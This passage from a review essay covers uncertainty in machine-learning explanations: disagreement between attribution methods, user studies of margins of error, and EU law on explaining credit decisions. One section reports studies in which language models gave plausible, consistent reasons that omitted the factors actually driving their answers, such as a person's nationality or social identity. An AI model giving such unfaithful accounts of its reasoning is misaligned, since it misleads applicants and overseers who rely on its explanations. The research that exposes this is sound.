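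Many practitioners check one explanation method against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

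Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both. If SHAP ranked income first and length of employment second, and LIME reversed them, their feature agreement for the top two would be 1 and their rank agreement would be 0.

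"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on four datasets, using enough samples that random variation between runs had little effect. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several cases, meaning that the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, which has 20 features compared with seven in COMPAS. It was severe for news articles, where rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001 when measured over individual pixels.

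Later work explains some of this disagreement without assuming that any method has failed. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that related features alone can cause disagreement, as they did between the marginal and conditional Shapley values of the simple linear model. The choice of model matters too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same prediction, and in 35.4% of them the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. In one example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions (38%) in the first and age (42%) in the second.

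*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between explanation methods as a sign that the explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that it is correct. That seems right, provided the methods don't share the same weakness. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, so the attack that Tang and colleagues studied can fool both at once. Agreement is also weaker evidence when developers have deliberately produced it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training, which lets developers choose how much they get. A lender that trained its model this way could no longer cite the agreement as an independent check.

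Human judgement is another possible standard. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven explanation methods tested on chest X-rays did significantly worse than radiologists. But a faithful explanation may have to differ from an expert's if the model relies on different evidence, as the network that recognised horses by a watermark did.

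The more direct approach is to change something and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder had separated out inside a text-processing model. When the researchers inserted a sentiment into a text, SHAP identified the affected features fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted one, SHAP scored 0.52 and 0.51 in two tests, although a separate measurement registered the deletion correctly in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion shifts many features, each by too little to detect. If so, an attribution near zero would be weak evidence that a feature played no part.

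### Reasons written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary words and state how confident it is in them. For example, a model assessing loan applications might write, "I refused this application because of the low income, and I am 95% confident in this reason." The model generated the 95% as text, in the same way as the reason, and neither is a measurement.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. It states that chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, fails this requirement because the text is not coupled to the computation. This is an assertion, not an experimental result, and it seems too strong as a general rule. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so reasoning written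 before the answer can affect the answer, though a reason written afterwards can't. Researchers can measure how closely either kind matches what drove the decision.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) compared two ways of estimating confidence in a language model's explanations of its answers. One asks the model to state its confidence as a number. The other measures how much the explanation changes after rephrasing the question or sampling new answers. The stated numbers were not reliable. The variation was more informative, because explanations that changed less tended to be more faithful.

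On this evidence, a model's stated confidence in its reasons does not track their faithfulness. The models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better, but a lender would need a new test before reporting a model's stated confidence to applicants. Asking the model for its reasons repeatedly is a better start. If it named income in six of ten runs and length of employment in the other four, the lender would learn that the stated reason varies between runs, which a reported confidence of 95% would not show.

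As with guided backpropagation, repetition can miss a wrong explanation, because a model can give the same false reason every time. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that can detect this. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a person's income or nationality, and writes realistic versions of the question with one concept changed. The researchers measure how much each change affects the first model's answers and how often its explanations cite each concept as a reason. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two.

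Suppose the test gave these results for a lender's model:

| Concept | Effect on the decision | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.02 | 90% |
| Length of employment | 0.05 | 60% |
| Debt | 0.03 | 50% |
| Nationality | 0.30 | 0% |

The correlation is -0.91. The explanations are consistent and sound reasonable, but they leave out the concept that matters most.

A correlation calculated from four concepts in one question is very imprecise. Matton and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model to combine evidence across questions, assuming that similar concepts have similar effects in different questions. The model produces credible intervals for the effects and for faithfulness. On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found explanations that hid the influence of a person's social identity. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading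 about which evidence had affected the answer.

These intervals are much more useful to a lender than the model's self-assessments because they come from experiments on the model. They still depend on the second language model changing only the intended concept. If it changed the nationality in an application and also made the writing less fluent, the measured effect would reflect both changes.

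## Studies with human readers and reviews of the research

An interval helps an applicant only if she reads it correctly and can use it. Suppose the lender's letter gives her income an attribution of -0.10, plus or minus 0.04, and her length of employment -0.09, plus or minus 0.04. She might conclude, correctly, that either could be the main reason. But she might also think the lender was unsure about refusing her, or skip the margins. Researchers have run few experiments with readers to find out which reaction is common. The BayesLIME study, for example, included human participants, but they never saw an interval.

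### Margins of error around attributions

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested margins of this kind directly. They analysed results from 131 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played quality inspectors at a winery. For each wine they saw five chemical readings and a model's quality score from 0 to 100, and they had to accept the wine if they thought its true score was above 50. Two of the readings, alcohol and vinegar taint, had measurement error. Everyone saw the margins around these readings and around the score. The researchers varied what else was on the screen:

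- no explanation
- plain attributions, with a number and a bar for each reading
- attributions with margins, which gave half the width of a 90% interval
- "suppressed" attributions, which moved credit away from the two uncertain readings
- suppressed attributions with margins

Each participant used two of the five versions and judged 15 wines with each.

The margins in this experiment estimate how much an attribution would change if a reading were slightly off. They do not cover other sources of uncertainty about the explanation, such as LIME's sampling error and the choice of settings. The lender's equivalent would be to report how much the -0.10 would change if the applicant had misstated her income by £1,000.

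Adding margins to plain attributions raised the average time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds and had no measurable benefit. Participants judged 12.0 of 15 wines correctly with the margins and 12.6 without, which was not a significant difference. Trust, confidence and perceived helpfulness didn't change significantly either. Wang, Zhang and Lim nevertheless advise against showing large margins, saying that these would worry users and limit their trust. The study's averages don't support that, although an exploratory analysis suggests that people respond to margins differently. When margins were shown, participants who tolerated uncertainty well gave scores about 2.1 points from the model's, compared with 3.6 points for the others.

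Suppression seemed to work much better. Participants got about 13.9 of the 15 wines right, and their average trust rose from 1.35 to 1.92 on a scale where 1 meant "slightly agree" and 2 meant "agree". But the researchers had chosen only wines for which the model's score was on the correct side of 50, so anyone who always copied the model would have got all 15 right. Any display that made people follow the model more closely would therefore have improved their results. With a model that was sometimes wrong, the same display might have caused more mistakes.

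Suppression also changes the explanation instead of reporting doubt about it. In one example, it cut the attribution for alcohol from +2.5 to +1.3, although the model used the reading as before. If the lender treated income as uncertain because applicants report it themselves, suppression might reduce its attribution from -0.10 to -0.05 and make length of employment the main reason. The letter would then look more dependable but explain the refusal less accurately. Wang, Zhang and Lim acknowledge that this could mislead some users, and let participants switch back to the original attributions.

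### How people misread the margins

The researchers also interviewed 12 people from a university, who thought aloud while judging one or two wines each. Most understood the attributions, and some found the margins useful. One assumed the margin of 1.9 around the total score was arbitrary until she saw how much each reading contributed to it.

Other participants misinterpreted the same numbers. One raised his estimate of the overall uncertainty when he saw the separate margins, although they only broke down a total he had already seen. Another expected the margins to add up to the total. Independent errors partly cancel, so the squares of the margins add up to the square of the total. For example, two margins of 0.04 combine to about 0.057, not 0.08.

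Several participants used only one end of the interval. Two subtracted the margin to be safe, while another added it and accepted a borderline wine because its score "has a chance to be above 50". Planning for the worst case can be sensible for an inspector, but these participants also changed their best estimate of the score, even though a symmetric margin is no reason to raise or lower it.

The most worrying case involved a participant who believed that a low level of vinegar taint should raise a wine's score. The model gave the taint level an attribution of -0.1 with a margin of 1.0. She took the margin to allow a positive value and raised her estimate by a full point. A wide interval around the attribution for an applicant's income could similarly let a loan officer keep whatever view he already held.

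### Ranges in counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual can also contain a range. The lender could tell the applicant that it would have accepted her with "£6,000 to £9,000 more" instead of "£6,000 more". Any amount in this range would work, which gives her some room for error if she acts on the explanation. The range is not a confidence interval and doesn't measure how likely the explanation is to be right.

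In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested such ranges with 236 people on Mechanical Turk, who estimated Dutch house prices with help from a model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no explanation, SHAP attributions, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals described changes to a house that would have lowered the model's predicted price by €50,000.

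In the first part, participants saw 20 houses with the model's predictions and explanations, and estimated the true prices. Errors were smaller than in the group that saw no explanation, by 0.164 standard deviations with ranges, 0.123 with single counterfactuals and 0.097 with attributions. Only the difference for ranges was statistically significant.

Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are better than other types of explanation, but they found no significant differences between the types. Their p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each comparison with the control group. The gap between ranges and single counterfactuals was 0.041, so chance could easily explain it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that ranges were better than no explanation.

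In the second part, participants estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing either. The groups did about equally well, so there was no sign that seeing ranges had helped people learn how the model worked.

In the last part, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the model do it for each of 30 houses. The group with ranges chose the model significantly more often than the control group when all ten features were visible. When the researchers hid three features, the difference disappeared. People's own estimates tended to be worse than the model's, so relying on it more was probably a good choice. But the researchers used the same model throughout, and ranges might have made people rely just as much on a bad one.

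### Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

Some methods that combine uncertainty with explanations answer a different question. They take doubt about the *prediction* and explain where it comes from. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, do this by training a second network to rebuild each input from the model's internal summary of it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the case is unlike the training data. The uncertainty assigned to feature $j$ is

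$$u_j=\omega_j\,|x_j-\hat x_j|$$

where $x_j$ is the real value, $\hat x_j$ is the rebuilt one and $\omega_j$ is the feature's share of the total attribution. If income had a share of 0.5 and a reconstruction error of 0.1, its uncertainty would be 0.05. Length of employment, with a share of 0.3 and an error of 0.6, would get 0.18. The lender would learn that length of employment was the larger source of doubt about the score, even though income had a larger effect on the score itself.

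Tracing a model's uncertainty to particular features can help people decide what information to collect. In one case, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer, and the method traced about half of the uncertainty to the yes-or-no feature "smoker". An oncologist replied that they needed to know how much the man smoked. But the figures of -0.10 for income and 0.18 for length of employment would still have no margin of error.

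The researchers tested the method with five medical experts and nine images of blood cells. The experts first saw the image, the model's prediction and an uncertainty score and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw a map that highlighted the sources of uncertainty and reported whether their confidence had changed.

Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers take this as evidence that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overreliance. However, three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so part of the problem may be that the experts received no warning, rather than that they ignored one.

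After seeing the maps, the experts tended to report more confidence in the correct predictions and less in the wrong ones with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the results were mixed. In four of these 15 responses, confidence in the wrong answer rose because the map highlighted the same features that the expert had found doubtful. The experts seem to have taken this overlap as a reason to trust the model's conclusion.

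The study was too small to establish how common these reactions are. It also had no control group, so the experts might have changed their minds because they looked at each image a second time. Because the study recorded changes in confidence instead of final diagnoses, it can't show whether the maps led to better decisions.

### Ways of showing uncertainty

Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI*, list visual, textual and numeric presentations, which can be quantitative, qualitative or implicit. The lender has at least five options:

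| Display | What the applicant would see |
|---|---|
| Number | "Income: -0.10, plus or minus 0.04" |
| Error bar or violin plot | A bar ending at -0.10, with a line or a curved shape showing the likely values |
| Shading | Paler colours for reasons that are less certain |
| Words | "Income and length of employment both counted against you. We cannot say which counted more." |
| Several explanations | "Three of our five models counted your income heavily against you. The other two hardly used it." |

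Evidence for choosing between formats for showing uncertainty is limited. Wang, Zhang and Lim first tried violin plots, which are wider at likelier values, but many people in their pilot study could not learn to read them well enough to pass a comprehension test. The researchers switched to numbers and coloured the uncertain ones yellow or orange, but did not test the colours separately. Röber and colleagues randomly presented their explanations as sentences, tables or pictures. The benefit of ranges on price estimates remained after they adjusted for the format.

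For a refusal letter, the wording that names both reasons seems safest, because it tells the applicant what the intervals mean in practice without asking them to interpret the numbers. None of these experiments tested such wording, though, so the lender should try it on readers first. Förster and colleagues expect people to react differently to uncertainty information depending on whether it comes from a system's provider or a third party, but note that researchers haven't studied this.

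### Trust and better decisions

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, but higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. One of the winery interviewees found the margins helpful because he could take them into account. He also trusted the system less, since he now knew about its "discrepancy". His reaction was quite reasonable, but it would count as a failure in a study that used trust ratings to measure success.

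Research on the reliability of predictions also has mixed results. According to *Uncertainty in XAI*, people trust a model more when they learn it is accurate, and adjust their trust if it performs differently than they were told. In another experiment in the review, explanations reduced trust when people also saw the confidence of individual predictions. Neither result settles whether an interval around an explanation would help.

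A better measure compares trust with actual performance. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses a basic version, which checks whether people trust good models more than bad ones. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) goes further. Its experiment on skin lesions varies how participants learn about a model's limitations. Participants judge 15 cases and estimate the quality of the predictions. They receive a bonus for accurate estimates, so they gain nothing by simply reporting high or low trust. Both experiments concern trust in the model, but researchers could test explanations the same way.

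For example, a lender could show test readers a refused application and its attributions, and give half of them margins of error for the attributions. It would ask each reader which change would get the application accepted, then run the model on the changed application to check the answer. If half of the readers without margins chose a change that worked, the lender would need about 390 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The test should include some misleading attributions, because useful margins would make readers rely less on those.

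### What the reviews found

Löfström and colleagues began their 2026 survey with 184 papers and excluded 110 after reading the abstracts. They added five by following references, read 79 in full and kept 46. Most of the 46 papers judged explanations indirectly, through the accuracy of the model or the numerical stability of the results. Only a few considered whether people could understand or trust the explanations, and these often asked experts whether an explanation fitted their knowledge of the field. Löfström and colleagues warn that judging explanations by the model's accuracy can confuse a good model with a good explanation.

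Four of the 46 papers concern Calibrated Explanations, a method that puts intervals around feature weights and around the predictions for alternative cases. It would be well suited to an experiment with readers because it can show both kinds of uncertainty, and researchers could turn either one off. The survey's first two authors, who helped develop the method, now list four priorities for the field, including user studies of how different displays affect trust and the quality of decisions.

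The survey searched only two databases, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science, for peer-reviewed work available by 5 April 2025. The experiments on house prices and blood cells came too late to be included. More surprisingly, the 2021 winery experiment is not among the 46 papers, although it is the kind of study the survey found to be rare. Löfström and colleagues also used an AI tool to look for missing papers, and none of its 25 suggestions led to an addition. But they checked those suggestions against the same two databases, so this check could not find papers missing from both. The survey is good evidence that tests with readers are uncommon, but its count of them is not reliable.

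Other reviews also report a shortage of user studies. In 2024, *Uncertainty in XAI* noted a lack of studies that show people the uncertainty of the explanation itself. For counterfactual explanations, Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing new methods include any evaluation with users.

Information-systems researchers have taken a broader view that includes the reader. A 2025 taxonomy by Förster and colleagues lists four sources of uncertainty: the data, the model, the explanation method and the human. The human source includes gaps in the reader's knowledge. For example, an applicant may not know what "plus or minus 0.04" means. The taxonomy is preliminary, since the researchers had completed only three of five planned rounds of work and had not yet interviewed outside experts.

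*Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026), a larger review, covers 92 papers selected from 923. Most of these papers studied the four sources of uncertainty separately. The review reports little evidence on how uncertainty, communicated or not, affects trust, reliance and decisions, and notes that most existing work covers only short-term effects.

The review's search for data uncertainty returned 241 papers, while its search for uncertainty in explanation methods returned only 60. Part of this difference may come from the search terms. The latter search used words related to fidelity and faithfulness, so a paper about stability or confidence intervals could appear only through one of the other searches.

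The lender can calculate a margin that combines several sources of uncertainty, but it has no similar formula for predicting how an applicant will interpret the result. If sampling error gives the income attribution a margin of 0.04, and possible mistakes in the stated income add an independent margin of 0.03, the combined margin is 0.05. The winery experiment showed participants the effect of measurement error alone, so its results don't show how people would respond to a combined margin.

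## Legal analysis in Europe: company directors, data protection and the AI Act

In Europe, an applicant refused a loan and the lender's directors may both need to know why a model gave its result. The applicant has a right to an explanation if the refusal was automated. The directors may have to compensate the company for its losses if they follow a model's recommendation without checking it. The rules do not mention margins of error for explanations, but Fresz and colleagues argue that people need confidence estimates to fulfil their duties under them.

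### The plausibility check for company directors

Directors owe their company a duty of care. In its ISION judgment of 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out what this duty requires when directors lack the expertise for a decision and seek outside advice:

1. They must consult an independent professional who is qualified to answer the question.
2. They must describe the company's circumstances fully and hand over all the necessary documents.
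3. They must carefully check whether the advice is plausible.

Directors who fail to do any of these things breach their duty, and in a lawsuit they must prove that they complied. Delaware has a comparable rule, which protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care.

Fresz and colleagues report a consensus among legal scholars that the ISION requirements should also apply to advice from a machine learning model. How directors could carry out the plausibility check is less clear. Suppose the lender's board is considering buying a smaller lender. A model recommends the purchase, and an explanation method gives the smaller lender's deposit growth as the main reason. The directors know that the deposits grew only because of a temporary bonus rate, so they can find the flaw and reject the advice without any knowledge of machine learning.

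This check works only if the explanation is correct. If the model hardly used the deposits, the directors have rejected its advice for an irrelevant reason. A false explanation that sounds sensible is more dangerous, because it can lead them to approve a recommendation that rests on an error.

Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations rest on errors that the directors would notice if they saw the model's real reasons. If the explanations give the real reasons for 12 of these and plausible false ones for the other eight, the directors will approve eight bad recommendations. Without some idea of how often the explanations are correct, the directors can't tell whether they are missing one bad recommendation or 15, so the explanations can't support a careful check.

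Fresz and colleagues conclude that directors need a confidence estimate for the prediction and another for the explanation. They need the first because they must consult a qualified expert. A model's average accuracy shows whether it is qualified in general, but the directors need to know whether it is qualified for the case they are deciding. They need the second because they must check the plausibility of the advice, and current methods can't guarantee that their explanations are correct. This is Fresz and colleagues' legal argument, which extends to software a rule that the court developed for human advisers.

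They also advise directors to save each explanation, and their own interpretation of any ambiguous explanation, in case of a later dispute. Saving the margin of error would be useful for the same reason, because it would show how much uncertainty the directors knew about when they decided.

### Whether directors need an explanation at all

Fresz and colleagues cite scholars who see no problem with using black-box models without explanations if the company monitors them properly and the results are correct. Others would replace the plausibility check with a duty to learn the basics of how the system works and to monitor it regularly. Fresz and colleagues object that this doesn't give people effective control over individual decisions and in practice passes the decision to the machine.

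Fresz and colleagues summarise a different argument, which the legal scholar Katja Langenbucher made in 2023. She argued that directors don't need a model's output to be explainable, because they can check it the way they check a human expert's opinion. They compare the expert's opinion with market knowledge, experience and intuition, without examining the mental processes that produced it.

Fresz and colleagues reply that this misdescribes the check. Directors must do more than compare the expert's conclusion with other evidence. They have to examine the report itself for wrong assumptions, missing information, contradictions and any other errors a layperson could recognise.

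The reply seems right about what the check involves, but it doesn't answer all of Langenbucher's argument. A human expert's report contains an argument that directors can test without knowing whether it matches the expert's private thinking. If the report adds up the smaller lender's debts incorrectly, its conclusion loses support whatever the expert had in mind. An attribution, by contrast, is a claim about how the model calculated its output, and a false one gives the directors nothing to check. The case for requiring faithful explanations, with an estimate of their reliability, is therefore strongest when a model supplies only a score or a recommendation. If it supplied a full report with figures and reasoning, the directors could test much of it on its merits.

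Scholars also disagree about whether algorithms should have to be more transparent than people. Fresz and colleagues see no legal reason to treat the two equally. If software can explain its decisions better than a person could, they would legally require it to do so. The same reasoning would support requiring standard errors for Shapley values, since ordinary software can already compute those errors.

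### Confidence requirements in three fields of law

Fresz and colleagues apply the same approach to data protection and to product safety and liability. They start from the properties that Nauta and colleagues list and add five about the process, such as whether people can object to a decision or its explanation.

| Field | Who reads the explanation | Its purpose | Confidence in the prediction | Confidence in the explanation |
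|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' decisions | Laypeople and experts in the subject | To check whether the advice is plausible | Needed | Needed |
| Right to explanation | Laypeople | To understand the decision and object to it | Needed | Needed, but weighed against privacy |
| Product safety and liability | Machine learning experts | To show, as far as possible, that the model has no errors | Needed | Not required |

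Fresz and colleagues don't explain why product safety needs no confidence estimate for explanations, but one reason may be that the people reading the explanations are experts. Engineers can run an inconsistent method many times and test any suspected defect on the model itself, so a false alarm only wastes some of their time. This reasoning works for finding defects but is weaker if the manufacturer wants to show that a model has none, because an unfaithful explanation could hide a defect such as discrimination. Fresz and colleagues accept that current explanations of complex models can't prove that a model has no defects, and for that purpose they prefer models that people can read directly.

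Most methods don't guarantee a correct explanation, so Fresz and colleagues suggest comparing several methods instead in all three fields. They acknowledge that methods can agree and still be wrong, and that there is no established way to settle a disagreement. The benchmark experiments suggest that lenders would often face such disagreements.

This substitute is probably more useful to directors than to applicants. The duty of care concerns how directors behave, and a board that compared three methods and looked into the differences could show that it had been careful. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, and the lender's diligence doesn't help her if all three methods gave the wrong reason.

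Disclosing confidence may also reveal personal data. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about cases they were trained on, so an unusually high confidence could reveal that someone had borrowed from this lender before. Fresz and colleagues suggest limiting how many explanations each user can request. The attack they cite uses prediction confidence, so the risk is less clear for a margin of error around an attribution.

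### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are still allowed in some cases, for example if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

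For years, scholars disagreed about whether these provisions amount to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of the question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that an automatically calculated credit score can itself be a "decision" if a lender relies heavily on it. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because another company sends the refusal. The judgment extended these rights to more cases, but it set no standard for how reliable an explanation must be and did not require a confidence estimate.

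The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the rating, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual profiling had led to the opposite result.

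The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, which must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The company can't satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The company must explain its model even if the model is complex.

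The judgment does not require a confidence estimate, but an unfaithful explanation would fail its test. If LIME samples too wide a neighbourhood and gives the wrong main reason, the lender has not described what its model did.

Even an exact attribution could fail to satisfy the judgment. For the model that used only income, the conditional Shapley values gave length of employment as the main reason, which would mislead the applicant about which of her data the lender had used. Marginal values seem much easier to reconcile with the judgment.

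A confidence estimate can help a lender avoid claiming more than it knows. If sampling error leaves it unclear whether income or length of employment mattered more, a letter that ranked them would be hard to defend as a description of what the lender's model did. Naming both without ranking them would also meet the requirement for concise language better than a page of intervals.

The Austrian court had also asked whether people must receive enough information to check that the explanation is accurate. Its expert thought they should, and proposed giving the woman a list of scores produced by the same calculation over the surrounding year. The Court of Justice did not adopt this requirement, but it held that a company that invokes trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which then examines it and decides how much the person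 may see.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like this, a national court could accept a simple explanation from the company of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. The lender's statement that it would have accepted the applicant with £6,000 more income is such an explanation, and it needs no margin for sampling error. Retraining the model later wouldn't make the statement false, because it describes a past decision. It would become unreliable only if the lender presented it as a promise about her next application.

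Before this judgment, Fresz and colleagues thought that a counterfactual alone might not be enough, because it explains very little about how a model reached its decision. They recommend providing attributions as well. The judgment is compatible with both views, since the Court wrote only that a national court *could* find such information sufficient.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit scoring. Under Article 13, providers (the organisations that develop these systems or put them on the market) must design them so that deployers (the organisations that use them) can interpret their output. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its level of accuracy. The accuracy level describes the system's performance over many cases, not whether a particular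 explanation is correct.

Article 13 therefore requires some information about the reliability of predictions, but no confidence estimate for explanations. An unreliable explanation tool could still cause a breach, because if the lender bought a model whose built-in tool often gave the wrong reasons, its loan officers could not interpret the scores properly. Fresz and colleagues note that the Act leaves open how transparent a system must be, and they hope that technical standards will settle this. Such standards could include confidence estimates.

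Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human makes the final choice with the help of a score.

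Article 86 does not mention confidence either, but an explanation that gives the wrong main reason does not describe the main elements of the decision, however clear it is. The right also covers the system's role, so a loan officer who overruled or adjusted a score would have to explain what part the score played. SHAP can't show this because it explains only the model.

Articles 13 and 86 have different starting dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product legislation. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Article 113.

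However, Article 86 may not yet help many applicants. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether any system already counts as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Read literally, the exemption could keep a private lender's current model outside Article 86 until the lender redesigns it after December 2027. It doesn't specify whether retraining the same type of model on data from new borrowers would count as a significant change. For now, if a lender refuses an applicant automatically, the GDPR gives her a firmer basis for requesting an explanation.

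### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to turn these broad duties into technical requirements. They interpreted Article 86 as requiring explanations that are short and stable, include the features that mattered and leave out those that didn't. They also treated resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement.

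They then rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. To get an overall score, they divided the ratings by five, averaged them within each group of properties and then averaged the groups. Mandatory properties had a weight of 1 and partial ones a weight of 0.5. For Article 86, their ratings give these results for five of the methods:

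| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules built with the help of SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues describe the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. Averaging makes them a weaker guide, because short rules lift Anchors to second place even though it has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory. A court would be unlikely to accept an explanation that changed from run to run just because it was short. Dividing by five also means that a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20.

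SHAP's lead depends on its perfect rating for faithfulness, which applies only to exact Shapley values. If a rough sampled estimate deserved a 3 on both faithfulness ratings, SHAP's overall score would fall to 0.67, slightly below Anchors' score. Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held, but they did not vary the ratings, which involve at least as much judgement.

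Confidence is not among the properties they rated, so their study can't settle whether the Act requires confidence estimates. It does show why an estimate would be useful. A lender can't tell from a high rating for SHAP in general whether the explanation in one applicant's letter is accurate, but the standard error of that explanation would at least reveal a poor sampling run.

### Grounds for overturning a decision

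An applicant may accept the lender's explanation and still think the refusal was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine what evidence would help her overturn it. They treat a decision as wrong if it conflicts with the lender's own standards. Suppose the lender accepts people who are at least 50% likely to repay. If 55% of people with the applicant's features repay, refusing her because a model scored her at 0.42 conflicts with that standard.

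They prove that common explanations, even when combined with correct intuitions about lending, can show only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have accepted a refused applicant if his income had been £50 higher. If the real applicant and the imaginary richer one deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the mistake could be accepting the richer applicant, in which case the refusal was right.

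LIME provides even weaker evidence. Suppose LIME estimates that each extra £1,000 of income lowers the score by 0.01, and the applicant correctly believes that a higher income never makes repayment less likely. This conflict doesn't prove that any nearby score is inaccurate unless LIME's line fits the model closely enough. The line's average squared error must be smaller than the variance of income's contribution to the line's predictions. If the incomes in LIME's altered copies have a standard deviation of £5,000, that variance is (0.01 × 5)² = 0.0025, so the line's typical error must be below 0.05. Without a measure of fit, such as the error term in BayesLIME, the applicant can't tell whether she has found a mistake. Even if she has, it may be too small to change any decision.

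Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is a mistake in the applicant's file. If the lender recorded her income as £6,000 less than it was, the correct figure would have given her a score of 0.51, and the lender should have accepted her. To find such mistakes, she needs to see her data and try a limited number of corrected values in the model. A counterfactual can help by showing how large a mistake would have to be to change the decision.

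The loan applicant could also provide relevant evidence that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender then has to judge how much this changes her chances of repaying, usually without a model that can do so. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to lead to a negotiation.

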